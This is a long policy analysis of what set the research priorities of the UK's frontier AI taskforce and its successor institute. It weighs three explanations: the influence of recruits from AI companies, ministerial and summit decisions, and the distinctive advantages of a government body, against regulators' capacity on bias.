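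In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within a community, a pattern far too strong to have arisen by chance. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of co-authorship, modestly below the 21.5% expected if the labels had been random. By the same keywords, 51% of these authors used both safety and ethics terms across their papers. Researchers mostly choose co-authors from their own side, but many know something about the other side's subject.

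To find out what each community studies, Silva and Oduro had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same six years. This gave them 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

| Share of papers that... | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| study people directly | 1.1% | 10.5% |
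| draw on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of the difference follows from how they defined the two fields. They placed most work on social bias in language models under ethics, as they acknowledge, so safety papers were bound to mention it less. Reading only abstracts would also miss harms that authors discuss later in a paper. The differences in method are harder to attribute to these choices, because a paper could have used interviews or field data and still counted as safety research.

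Harding and Kirk-Giannini noticed a similar split in how researchers talk. Safety researchers tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. If the institute hired mostly from the safety side, it would probably inherit that goal, along with a habit of testing models in isolation from their users. There are four plausible ways the habits of thousands of conference authors could become the policy of one institute.

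### Recruits helped to scope the programme

The simplest way recruits' backgrounds could have set the priorities is that the institute asked recruits what to study. In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that Krueger would work with the Taskforce "as it scopes its research programme" before the summit. Krueger, whose group worked on alignment, thus helped to draw up the first agenda. In October Hogarth reported that the research team and its partners were developing the programme.

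Leung had a similar opportunity, since she could influence the institute's questions and choose many of the people who would answer them. Perrigo, who profiled her for TIME, described her as responsible for staffing the institute and for designing and overseeing its tests of whether AI models could assist cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Her influence grew in August 2025, when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, succeeding Matt Clifford, as Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). Irving wrote his own list of possible research topics on a whiteboard while he was still deciding whether to join.

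These examples are strong evidence that recruits had the opportunity to shape the priorities, but weaker evidence that they changed them. The report that announced Krueger's role opens with two dangers, the threat to cybersecurity from AI systems that write software and the threat to biosecurity from AI systems that model biology. It attributes the Taskforce's mission to the prime minister. Krueger had probably arrived a few weeks earlier, so he may have helped to write that opening. But he may equally have filled in the details of a plan whose main priorities somebody else had already chosen.

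Career civil servants also held several of the posts with influence over priorities. Ilott, the director, came from the prime minister's office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's COVID-19 strategy team. According to his official biography, Burnikell "set research strategy" and led the technical research and evaluation teams as deputy director of the research unit. He had come through a civil service graduate scheme, and the biography mentions no background in AI companies. Among less senior staff, Rebecca Anselmetti manages research strategy for the institute's work on societal resilience. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Rebecca Anselmetti*, she came from AI policy work in DSIT.

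Burnikell is the hardest case for the recruitment explanation, because his government biography describes him in the role that critics assign to recruits from AI companies. How much this weakens the critics' argument depends on when he worked on strategy. The biography gives no dates for that work but places it in his "most recent" earlier post, which suggests that it came after the first agenda. A civil servant without technical training would also have relied on colleagues such as Irving to tell him which experiments were feasible and which dangers were close. The biography shows that recruits did not have sole control of strategy, but not how often he overruled them.

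Security officials also had a say. The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. Three others came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other two were Clifford and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described AI researchers and national-security officials running the institute's tests together. Such officials would be likely to ask about weapons and hacking regardless of who else was involved. They would be less likely to ask whether an AI system might escape human control, so the influence of researchers like Christiano is easier to believe on that subject.

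### People test what they know how to test

A researcher who has spent years attacking chatbots to find their weaknesses can start the same work at the institute in her first week. To study discrimination in hiring, she would have to find employers willing to share their records, learn some employment law and recruit participants. Even if she had no opinion about which risk is worse, she would probably begin with what she could already do. Judging by Silva and Oduro's figures, researchers trained in AI safety would be skilled at automated tests but have very little experience of studying people or institutions.

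The institute's work on AI systems that act on their own fits this account well. One of the Taskforce's first partners was ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources without help. The institute therefore had access to people who already had tests for a risk that few others in 2023 knew how to measure.

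Summerfield's appointment, on the social side of the institute, is probably the best evidence that a leader's training affected what the institute studied. Cognitive neuroscientists like him learn about people through controlled experiments, and the institute's later work on human influence consists largely of such experiments. A specialist in auditing algorithms might instead have checked whether models treat groups of users differently. But managers who already wanted experiments would also have had good reason to choose Summerfield.

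Recruits' backgrounds do not explain the work on biological weapons well. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, only one was mainly about biological risk and 11 were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Adding the papers on control and on scheming or deceptive AI brings the count to 28, or 1.3% of the total. Most safety researchers at these conferences studied how models work internally, attacked them or trained them to behave better. The paper counts probably understate the community's experience, because companies and non-profits publish many of their tests as reports outside conferences. Still, a typical recruit from AI safety would have known little about pathogens.

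The Taskforce had to go outside its own team for knowledge of biology. By October 2023 its partners included Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and the research organisation RAND. The Taskforce must therefore have decided to study biology before it had the skills to do so. Recruits' habits can help explain the institute's interest in autonomous AI and its preference for automated tests, but it must have had some other reason to study biological weapons.

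### Lower pay and a strong mission

Hogarth wrote in his second progress report, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." According to Perrigo, Leung took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI. The AI Security Institute still calls itself a "mission-driven research organisation" on its website.

An offer like this changes who accepts. Suppose 100 engineers could do a job and 20 of them worry about catastrophic risk. If 15 of those 20 would accept a much lower salary for the sake of the mission, but only 8 of the other 80 would, then the worried engineers make up a fifth of the pool but almost two thirds of the willing applicants. These numbers are invented, but an employer can end up with like-minded staff in this way without asking anyone what they believe. A wider pay gap would probably strengthen the effect.

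At least one senior recruit has described such a motive. In *Why I joined AISI*, an essay meant partly to attract applicants, Irving wrote that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI. Safety research inside AI companies also speeds up AI, a trade-off he often thought worthwhile but found uncomfortable. He called working at an organisation focused on safety a "personal relief". The essay is good evidence that the institute's mission appealed to someone who already feared severe risks, and that it led him to give up one of the best research jobs in the field.

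But the mission attracts more than one kind of person. Hogarth's October report presented it as holding AI companies accountable in the public interest, which could appeal to someone worried about catastrophe, the power of large companies or discrimination. Leung told TIME that decisions about AI systems should belong to people outside the organisations developing them. That is an argument about democratic legitimacy, and it would apply equally to a biased hiring program.

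A recruit's former employer is also a poor guide to what they believe. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the Taskforce's work with the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had been at OpenAI too, where she ran the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, a field of engineering much older than the AI safety community. Anyone counting former OpenAI staff would group her with Leung. Someone from DeepMind might likewise have spent years on alignment or on making a product cheaper to run.

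Timing further limits what self-selection can explain. Lower pay can favour people who believe in a mission only once the mission exists, and Hogarth was already advertising one in September 2023, when he said he was particularly looking for researchers interested in "technical risk assessments of frontier models". Self-selection can explain how the institute came to have staff who would keep its focus on catastrophic risk if ministers lost interest, but it does much less to explain why Hogarth sought such staff in the first advertisement.

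### Partners and recruits from the same networks

People tend to hire people they know or people recommended by someone they trust. In a field as small as AI safety was in 2023, this could quickly have produced a staff with similar views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk from AI as having built their own intellectual world outside universities, so a recruiter relying on contacts there would rarely have met anyone from AI ethics.

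Hogarth's reports contain unusually direct evidence of such recruiting. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2023, he thanked AI researchers who had been telling their networks to join the Taskforce, and others who had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote it. He said he had not known about their efforts. Before Irving joined, he talked to many people, and all but one advised him to choose the institute over an AI company.

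Each well-known recruit also made the next one easier to attract. When Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". After he agreed to join, Hogarth invited readers who would love to work with Irving, Summerfield, Leung and Gal to apply. Irving was known for his work on debate, a proposed way of aligning AI systems more capable than people, so his presence would have appealed most to researchers who already cared about that problem.

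The Taskforce's choice of partners shows a similar overlap. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partner organisations, four of which worked mainly on severe risks from advanced AI: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety had each employed members of the Taskforce's staff. ARC Evals had grown out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had co-founded, and he was on the Taskforce's advisory board.

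The other seven partners had more varied interests. They included RAND, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits, whose expertise matched the government's concern with weapons and hacking. OpenMined built tools that gave researchers secure access to AI models and data. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. The Taskforce's leaders also recruited Chowdhury, who had led a team on ethics and accountability at Twitter, so they were evidently not limited to a closed network and could find people outside the AI safety community when they looked.

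The order of announcements also makes it difficult to say who brought in whom. Hogarth named Redwood Research, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety as partners on the same day that he announced Gal and Krueger, seven weeks before he announced Leung and five months before he announced Irving. Leung and Irving, the two recruits whom critics could most easily cite as having come from AI companies, therefore had no part as staff members in choosing those partners. Either the first few researchers had suggested the partners, or Hogarth and his officials already knew whom to approach.

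## The case that ministers and summits set the priorities

In the months before Hogarth announced his first researchers and partners on 7 September 2023, ministers funded the Taskforce, turned it towards safety, obtained promises of access to AI models and called an international summit for November. According to the ministerial explanation, these decisions settled what the institute would study, and its recruits would have had the same remit whatever their backgrounds. This explanation can be checked against the decisions' dates, which are public.

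### From national capability to safety, March to June 2023

Ministers wrote little about catastrophe at the start of 2023. In their March white paper on AI regulation, they gave six examples of possible harm: deepfake pornography, dangerous advice from a chatbot, a lending tool that offers different terms by race or gender, household devices that record private conversations, political disinformation and automated cyber attacks. They discussed extreme risks much later, in a box about a proposed central unit for monitoring AI. The unit would watch for unlikely but very damaging events, such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks".

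In the white paper, they gave the Taskforce the different task of helping Britain build its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers had received advice along these lines. In a December 2022 memo, the AI Council, a group of outside experts that advised the government, had called for rapid action to build national capability, according to its paper *The UK Foundation Models Opportunity* (2023).

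Sunak and Donelan launched the Taskforce on 24 April with much the same purpose. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, they planned to invest the money in infrastructure for foundation models and in AI for public services, and expected the first pilots within six months. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop", but her reason was that they would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The day after the launch, Pieters (2023) concluded in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the main motive appeared to be economic growth, so at least one reader there did not see the launch as a victory.

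On 24 May 2023, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and the three CEOs agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that it began with economic opportunities, and that Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let his government test their newest models before release.

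This account supports the ministerial explanation because in it the prime minister raises the subject himself. But its reference to the Center for AI Safety's declaration is doubtful, because the Center published the declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak had heard about it in advance or the sources confused two conversations. If he had heard about it, a text from the AI safety community was influencing him before the Taskforce had a chair.

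In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced plans for the summit and the companies' promise of "early or priority access". He also said the Taskforce's £100 million meant the British government was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other. Seven weeks earlier, he and Donelan had presented the same £100 million mainly as an investment in British capability and public services.

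Sunak had already publicly turned the Taskforce towards safety when the government announced Hogarth as chair, six days after this speech. However, ministers had presumably been talking to Hogarth before the announcement, and he may have asked for a safety remit as a condition of taking the job. They also knew roughly what his views were, because in April he had published an article in the Financial Times warning that a race towards "God-like AI" could lead to the destruction of the human race.

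Ministers made safety research "a key focus" for the months before the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth attributed the vision of expanding AI safety to the prime minister. Chloe Smith was then technology secretary. Donelan had held the post when the Taskforce began and held it again by September. The new direction continued through both changes, which suggests that it came more from Downing Street than from the department.

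### The summit as a deadline

Hogarth had less than five months between his appointment and the summit on 1 and 2 November. Ministers had chosen the summit's subject and date, which probably influenced the Taskforce's work even where they gave no instructions about research. A team that had to show foreign governments something about the dangers of frontier AI at the summit would choose projects that could produce results in time.

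The early partnerships fit the view that ministers and summits set the priorities. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce planned to work with ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for autonomous abilities, on risks "just beyond the frontier" in the run-up to the summit. Its work with the Center for AI Safety, which was meant to involve the wider scientific community, had the same deadline. A long study of how employers use hiring software would not have helped Sunak at the November summit.

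The old remit persisted for a time. On 7 September, Hogarth gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the Taskforce's new name. But in a written statement to Parliament that month, ministers still described the £100 million as money to help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI. In the same statement, they listed research on evaluating what models can do among the possible areas of international collaboration at the summit. Evaluation was therefore on the diplomatic agenda two months before the institute existed.

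Sunak (2023) gave his fullest account of AI's dangers on 26 October in the speech announcing the institute, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyber attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

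The speech covers nearly every kind of misuse that the institute went on to study. In it, the prime minister named fraud and child sexual abuse well before the institute built up specialist staff to deal with them. The institute was still hiring for a separate team on criminal misuse in July 2025.

However, the speech came late enough for recruits to have influenced it. The Taskforce had employed AI researchers since the summer, and Leung had just arrived. Sunak also had the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, which he published the same day. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to comments on its white paper, ministers credited reports by DSIT and the Government Office for Science with laying the groundwork for the summit's agreement on scientific evidence. Sunak's warning about weapons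 could have come from any of these sources, so the speech is weaker evidence of an independent ministerial choice than his speech in June.

### What the commitments required

The government made five commitments between June 2023 and May 2024 that affected the institute's work. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at the summit, is the best known, but it required less of the institute than some of the others.

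| Commitment | What it meant for the institute | Risks named | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' access pledge, June 2023 | A chance to test new models early | None in particular | The kind of access, and what to test for |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | A general duty on governments to develop testing tools and public-sector expertise | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; separately, fairness, bias and privacy | How to divide effort between them |
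| Testing agreement between governments and companies, 2 November 2023 | Tests of new models before and after release | National security, safety and societal harms | Which harms to test for first |
| International scientific report, agreed November 2023 | Running the secretariat | The capabilities and risks of advanced AI in general | The choice of risks, which fell to the writers |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Helping to work out when a model's abilities become too dangerous | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight | Where the limits should be, and how to test for them |

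None of these was a treaty or a law. "Required" here means that ministers had publicly promised something and would have been embarrassed if the institute had not delivered it.

The Bletchley Declaration discusses everyday and severe risks separately. In a passage about AI of every kind, it says that fairness, "bias mitigation, privacy and data protection" need attention. It then discusses frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The programme of cooperation at the end, which includes safety testing and scientific research, concerns these frontier risks. An official who used the declaration to plan a laboratory would consider work on discrimination worthwhile but would find most of the promised activity directed at frontier AI.

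The testing agreement was broader, with governments and companies agreeing to work together on tests for societal harms as well as threats to national security. A programme on bias in new models would have met the commitment, as a programme on hacking did, but someone still had to decide how much of each to do.

The institute depended most on the commitment to give it access to companies' models, which Sunak announced before anyone had settled what access meant. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street spent the following weeks trying to work this out. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow much deeper study than conversation does. The companies regarded this as out of the question, and officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The companies agreed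 not to keep logs of the tests. The pledge covered only the Taskforce, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in its founding paper for the institute that it would "seek" the same access for the new body.

The scientific report followed from Sunak's proposal for a global expert panel, which he modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The government commissioned Bengio to chair the writing, with advice from representatives of the countries at the summit, and placed the secretariat in the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology specified that the report would summarise existing research without recommending policy. This commitment involved the institute in work on other risks as well as catastrophic ones. In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio's group discussed bias and loss of control in the same chapter, as two ways AI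 systems can malfunction, and also covered privacy and the labour market.

The Seoul summit came too late to explain the institute's first priorities. At the summit, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union described severe risks from chemical and biological weapons and from systems that evade human oversight. The institute had already announced work on both subjects by February 2024, and it ran tests in April. Britain co-hosted the summit, so the institute's work may have influenced the wording.

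The Seoul summit probably made the existing priorities harder to change. Once governments and companies had agreed to define dangerous levels of capability, they needed somebody to measure capability. By January 2025 the institute was developing "capability thresholds" that would indicate severe risk and could trigger stricter regulation, according to TIME.

### Who answered to whom

Ministers also had formal authority over the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was part of DSIT, whose ministers answered to Parliament for it. The department's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending, which was subject to the Treasury's usual controls. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

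This chain continued after the Taskforce became the institute, and it gave ministers influence through funding. They intended to keep funding the institute at its 2024 to 2025 level for the rest of the decade, but only if it could show it still needed that much public money. A chair who wanted to take the institute in a direction ministers disliked would have risked its budget.

But ministers' formal authority to stop work doesn't show that they chose it. The government modelled the Taskforce on its COVID-19 vaccine taskforce so that Hogarth and his staff would have delegated authority to "make decisions at pace", as it said when it appointed him. It also promised regular checks as the scope and work programme developed, mainly to deal with his possible conflicts of interest. Ministers had deliberately given up some control over details so that the Taskforce could move faster.

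Few politicians could have judged the details of the institute's work. Sunak could decide that the state should know whether a chatbot helps terrorists, but he was in no position to choose between two ways of measuring this, or to notice if staff left out a danger because none of them knew how to test for it. The institute's accountability to ministers is therefore good evidence that ministers chose broad fields such as biological weapons, but poor evidence that they chose individual projects.

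### Which research areas came before the specialists

To show which came first in each research area, the table lists the earliest ministerial document or speech described above that named the area, and the first specialist or partner organisation in that area that the Taskforce or institute announced. Announcement dates are only a rough guide to when people began to have influence.

| Research area | Earliest ministerial mention | First announced specialists | Which came first |
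|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | White paper, March 2023 | Trail of Bits, September 2023 | Ministers |
| Biological misuse | White paper, March 2023, in half a sentence | Gryphon Scientific, October 2023 | Ministers |
| Loss of control, as a general concern | White paper, March 2023, as existential risk | David Krueger and ARC Evals, September 2023 | Ministers |
| Tests of whether AI can copy itself and operate alone | Founding paper, November 2023 | ARC Evals, September 2023 | Specialists |
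| Tests of safeguards | Founding paper, November 2023 | Taskforce researchers hired for red-teaming, September 2023 | Specialists |
| Bias and privacy | White paper, March 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, September 2023 | Ministers |
| Persuasion by AI | Founding paper, November 2023 | Chris Summerfield, February 2024 | Ministers |

Ministers named the three dangers most often associated with the institute's focus on catastrophe before the Taskforce announced anyone to study them. The strict claim that recruits introduced the subject is therefore false for cyber and biological misuse. This is especially clear for biological misuse, because the Taskforce had to get its expertise in that area from partners.

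The evidence on autonomous AI is mixed. Politicians had mentioned existential risk in March and May, so the general concern came from ministers, but the idea of testing whether a model can copy itself very probably came from specialists. An institute could also have responded to that concern by commissioning forecasts or studying how companies supervise their systems. Testing for self-copying was ARC Evals' particular method, and the Taskforce described this work two months before ministers listed autonomous replication in the founding paper.

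Safeguards became a priority in a similar way. A minister who feared that criminals would misuse chatbots would naturally want to know how easily criminals could get round the safety rules, so the idea of testing safeguards needed little specialist knowledge. But Hogarth already listed red-teaming among his researchers' tasks in September, so the timing still favours the view that staff set this priority.

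When a priority first appears in the founding paper, it is hard to tell whether ministers or staff chose it. Donelan presented the paper to Parliament, so it is a ministerial document, but Krueger, Rajkumar or members of the research team may already have drafted the list that ministers approved. The evidence that ministers chose persuasion is therefore weak, even though the paper listed it three months before Summerfield arrived.

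A stricter test would therefore use only what ministers had published before Hogarth's appointment. Cyber attacks, biosecurity, existential risk, disinformation, bias and privacy pass this test, but autonomous replication and tests of safeguards do not. Alignment is a special case because ministers called it "an important area of research" in the white paper but described it as something developers were exploring and gave the Taskforce no part in it.

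The strict test also shows how little ministers had decided in March. They had put biosecurity and existential risk in a single sentence and assigned both to a different unit. A passing mention in a long policy document is weak evidence of a priority, because the government may never spend money on it. The decisions of May and June are better evidence, because Sunak then committed money, his own time and an international summit to AI safety.

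### The people who advised ministers

Critics can accept all these dates and still object that ministers had been listening to people who shared the later recruits' concerns. If so, an early ministerial decision may have resulted from the AI safety community's influence.

Rajkumar is the best example. Donelan recruited him in April 2023, around the time the Taskforce launched, and the Frontier AI Taskforce reported in September that he had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. Hogarth, who wrote this, had a reason to make the job sound important, since the report was meant to attract more researchers and he ended the passage with "We need more Nitarshans!" But he also worked closely with Rajkumar and could see his work. The timing fits the claim, since the turn towards safety came within weeks of Rajkumar's reported arrival.

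Matt Clifford had even better access. He co-founded the startup investor Entrepreneur First and chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. He advised Sunak and the technology secretary on developing the Taskforce from the April launch until Hogarth's appointment, then became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. In June 2023 he told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government or being seconded to it. He said most people in policy were unfamiliar with arguments about risk that his audience would know well. A government spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the core effective altruism movement.

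Clifford's speech shows that a close adviser wanted people from this community in government. It also suggests he did not think they had taken over, since his listeners would hardly have needed such encouragement if officials had already known their arguments.

Think tanks offered advice from outside. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a response to the white paper in which a researcher welcomed the sentence on existential risk and looked forward to advising the government on the new monitoring functions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading AI companies would share information about evaluations of their models' capabilities. Sunak's access agreement is broadly similar, but the recommendation may not have inspired it. The consultation on the white paper ran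 until 21 June, so the recommendation may have come after the Downing Street meeting.

The London think tank's other contacts came later still. In July its staff presented a paper on regulating frontier models to a Downing Street meeting that included the prime minister's AI advisers. In August it was arranging for its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to work in DSIT one day a week before the summit. By then Sunak had made the main decisions. The Taskforce added "frontier" to its name in September, but Sunak had already spoken of "frontier labs" on 12 June, before the July presentation. The secondment could have affected the summit's agenda, but not the decision to hold it.

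Ministers also heard from people with other priorities. The AI Council had pressed for national capability, and the April launch largely followed that advice. By 7 July the UK government (2023) was calling the council's members "former" and planned to use their expertise as part of a wider group. The council had lost its standing as other advisers gained influence. This supports the critics' objection, since it suggests that ministers' priorities changed along with their advisers. It is also consistent with the prime minister having changed his mind and then wanting different advice.

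The heads of the AI companies were also among the advisers. They had a commercial interest in how the government treated their products, and they had the prime minister's attention for about an hour when his policy was changing. Sunak gave their warnings as one of his reasons for acting, saying in an October speech that leaders had a responsibility to take the risks seriously when "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were warning about them. He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in that speech.

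The objection therefore considerably weakens the idea that ministers reached their views alone, since the AI safety community and the AI companies very probably helped to convince Sunak. It gives less support to the claim about recruitment. If advisers persuaded the prime minister in May 2023, the government would still have wanted tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control in the autumn, even with a research team drawn from universities and security agencies. Different recruits would mainly have changed how the government carried out those tests.

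Rajkumar is hard to classify because he was both an adviser to ministers and, by Hogarth's count, the department's first frontier AI researcher. If he counts as a recruit, then one recruit did help to set the original direction. But he did so by persuading elected politicians, who could have refused. Critics who worry about a small community's influence on government may find that no more reassuring. But a more varied staff at the institute would not have solved that problem, so they would need to look at how ministers choose their advisers.

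### Bias was part of the remit

When Sunak announced the institute, he said it would explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". A week later, the founding paper kept such harms in the remit. If the institute had simply carried out what ministers announced, it should have done substantial work on these harms from the beginning.

Ministers' emphasis may explain part of the gap. Sunak gave bias half a sentence in his speech and left discrimination out of his list of dangers. His staff could reasonably have concluded that he cared much more about weapons. Ministers had also given other bodies responsibility for discrimination. In its white paper, the government pointed to the Equality Act and data protection law, and suggested that the financial regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could promote technical standards for reducing bias. Institute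 staff who read this might have seen discrimination as a job for those regulators.

The same white paper gives a good reason not to leave bias to the regulators. Ministers warned in it that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, because so many different products use them. A general chatbot that gives worse advice to some groups of people may therefore have no regulator, unlike a lending tool, which has an obvious one. The institute had early access to such chatbots, and its role under the founding paper included examining them for bias.

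Ministers' priorities therefore explain why the institute studied severe risks better than they explain why it did so little on bias. Ministers under Sunak kept bias in the announced remit, and Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, publicly removed it only in February 2025. Until then, the institute's leaders could have given bias more staff and money without contradicting ministers' public statements.

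## The case that the work only a government can do set the priorities

A third explanation could account for both the institute's focus on severe risks and how little it did on bias. On this view, a state laboratory should do what universities, companies and regulators cannot, which in AI mostly means testing for dangers to national security. The institute gives this reason itself, most clearly in the 2025 criteria that favour work a government-backed body is best placed to deliver. Economists would call this an argument from comparative advantage, meaning that an organisation should do the work where its lead over the alternatives is greatest, even if it could do other things well.

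A version of this argument appears in the founding paper of November 2023, so officials did not invent it to justify choices they had already made. But the nature of the work could shape the agenda only through ministers or staff who looked at what other organisations were doing and chose priorities accordingly.

### From secret knowledge to tests

To find out whether a chatbot would help somebody make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps amateurs usually fail at and whether the chatbot's answers are correct. Much of the chemistry is in textbooks, but some of what states know about weapons programmes and terrorist plots is secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology therefore claimed that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security".

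The AI Security Institute gets much of this knowledge from partners. Those it names include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. It also consults the Home Office and law enforcement for its work on crime.

Access to models before their release also matters, because a warning is most useful while the developer can still act on it. DSIT observed in 2023 that companies' safety research had no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limited what companies could tell each other. A government body could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them. The institute has since had access that ordinary users lack. For example, it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests.

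The institute's cyber work combines knowledge of threats with access to unreleased models. Staff work with security officials to identify attacks that could cause serious harm and the skills an AI model would need to make them possible. They test models for those skills before release and share the results with the developer and people in government. A university could write hacking tasks but might not know which attacks worry the intelligence agencies. The developer has the model and the engineers, but also a commercial interest in the result.

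A government can also keep its test questions secret. Developers may train their models on a published test, after which a high score means little. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), based on 16 expert interviews and a literature review, suggested keeping some evaluations confidential for this reason. The AI Security Institute holds back some tasks for its own use from AgentHarm, its public benchmark of how readily AI agents carry out malicious requests.

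This reasoning explains the biological weapons work better than recruits' backgrounds do, since the Taskforce had to bring in biological expertise from outside. It also explains the work on criminal misuse, which depends on police knowledge and was never a main concern of the AI safety community.

But parts of the programme need no secrets. One query in the institute's tests on crime is about how to embezzle money from a company without its auditors noticing, and an experienced accountant could judge the answers. The government's advantage in access to models was also less secure than its advantage in knowledge. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the early access to their latest models that it had requested. ARC Evals, a private body, had meanwhile tested models from two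 leading companies. Access had to be negotiated, and a private body with a good reputation could do that too.

### The regulators' share of the work

If the institute concentrates on weapons and hacking, someone else has to deal with discrimination and privacy. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, ministers promised to help regulators build technical expertise and expected the institute's staff to help develop the approach to highly capable general-purpose models.

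At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities related to AI. The two most relevant here are the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now called the Information Commission. The EHRC enforces the Equality Act, which bans discrimination by employers and service providers, and the ICO enforces data protection law.

Both regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, along with the communications regulator Ofcom. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, they considered the law largely adequate for discrimination caused by AI but said they lacked capacity. They can act on how an organisation uses an AI system, but none can refuse a new AI product or require prior approval for it. Much of their enforcement happens only after something has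 gone wrong.

The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called equivalent to a 35% cut. The institute gets nearly four times as much, £66 million a year. The EHRC also has to cover every kind of discrimination and human rights problem, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Stephenson said the commission would like to do "a great deal more" on AI if it had the money. With its current budget and remit, the EHRC can take up some complaints about a hiring tool, but it is unlikely to run a laboratory that tests each new model.

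The ICO was more confident, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy and data protection were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. It also works with Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the main arrangement for sharing expertise on digital technology. The EHRC, the main regulator for discrimination, is not one of the forum's four members.

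Regulators can sometimes influence a major product at its launch. In November 2026, Meta amended the terms of Muse, its personal AI agent, to make them fairer for British consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The CMA announced the change and warned that it would enforce consumer law if necessary. But while a regulator can assess a contract by reading it, it would have to test an agent or obtain data about its users to find out whether the agent gives worse advice to some groups.

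In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that this division of responsibility leaves gaps. It objected that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. An employer who buys a hiring tool, for example, may be responsible for its discrimination without being able to inspect the model behind it. The committee asked for a new AI law and a dedicated regulator. In its November response, the government committed to neither and did not agree to put the institute on a statutory footing.

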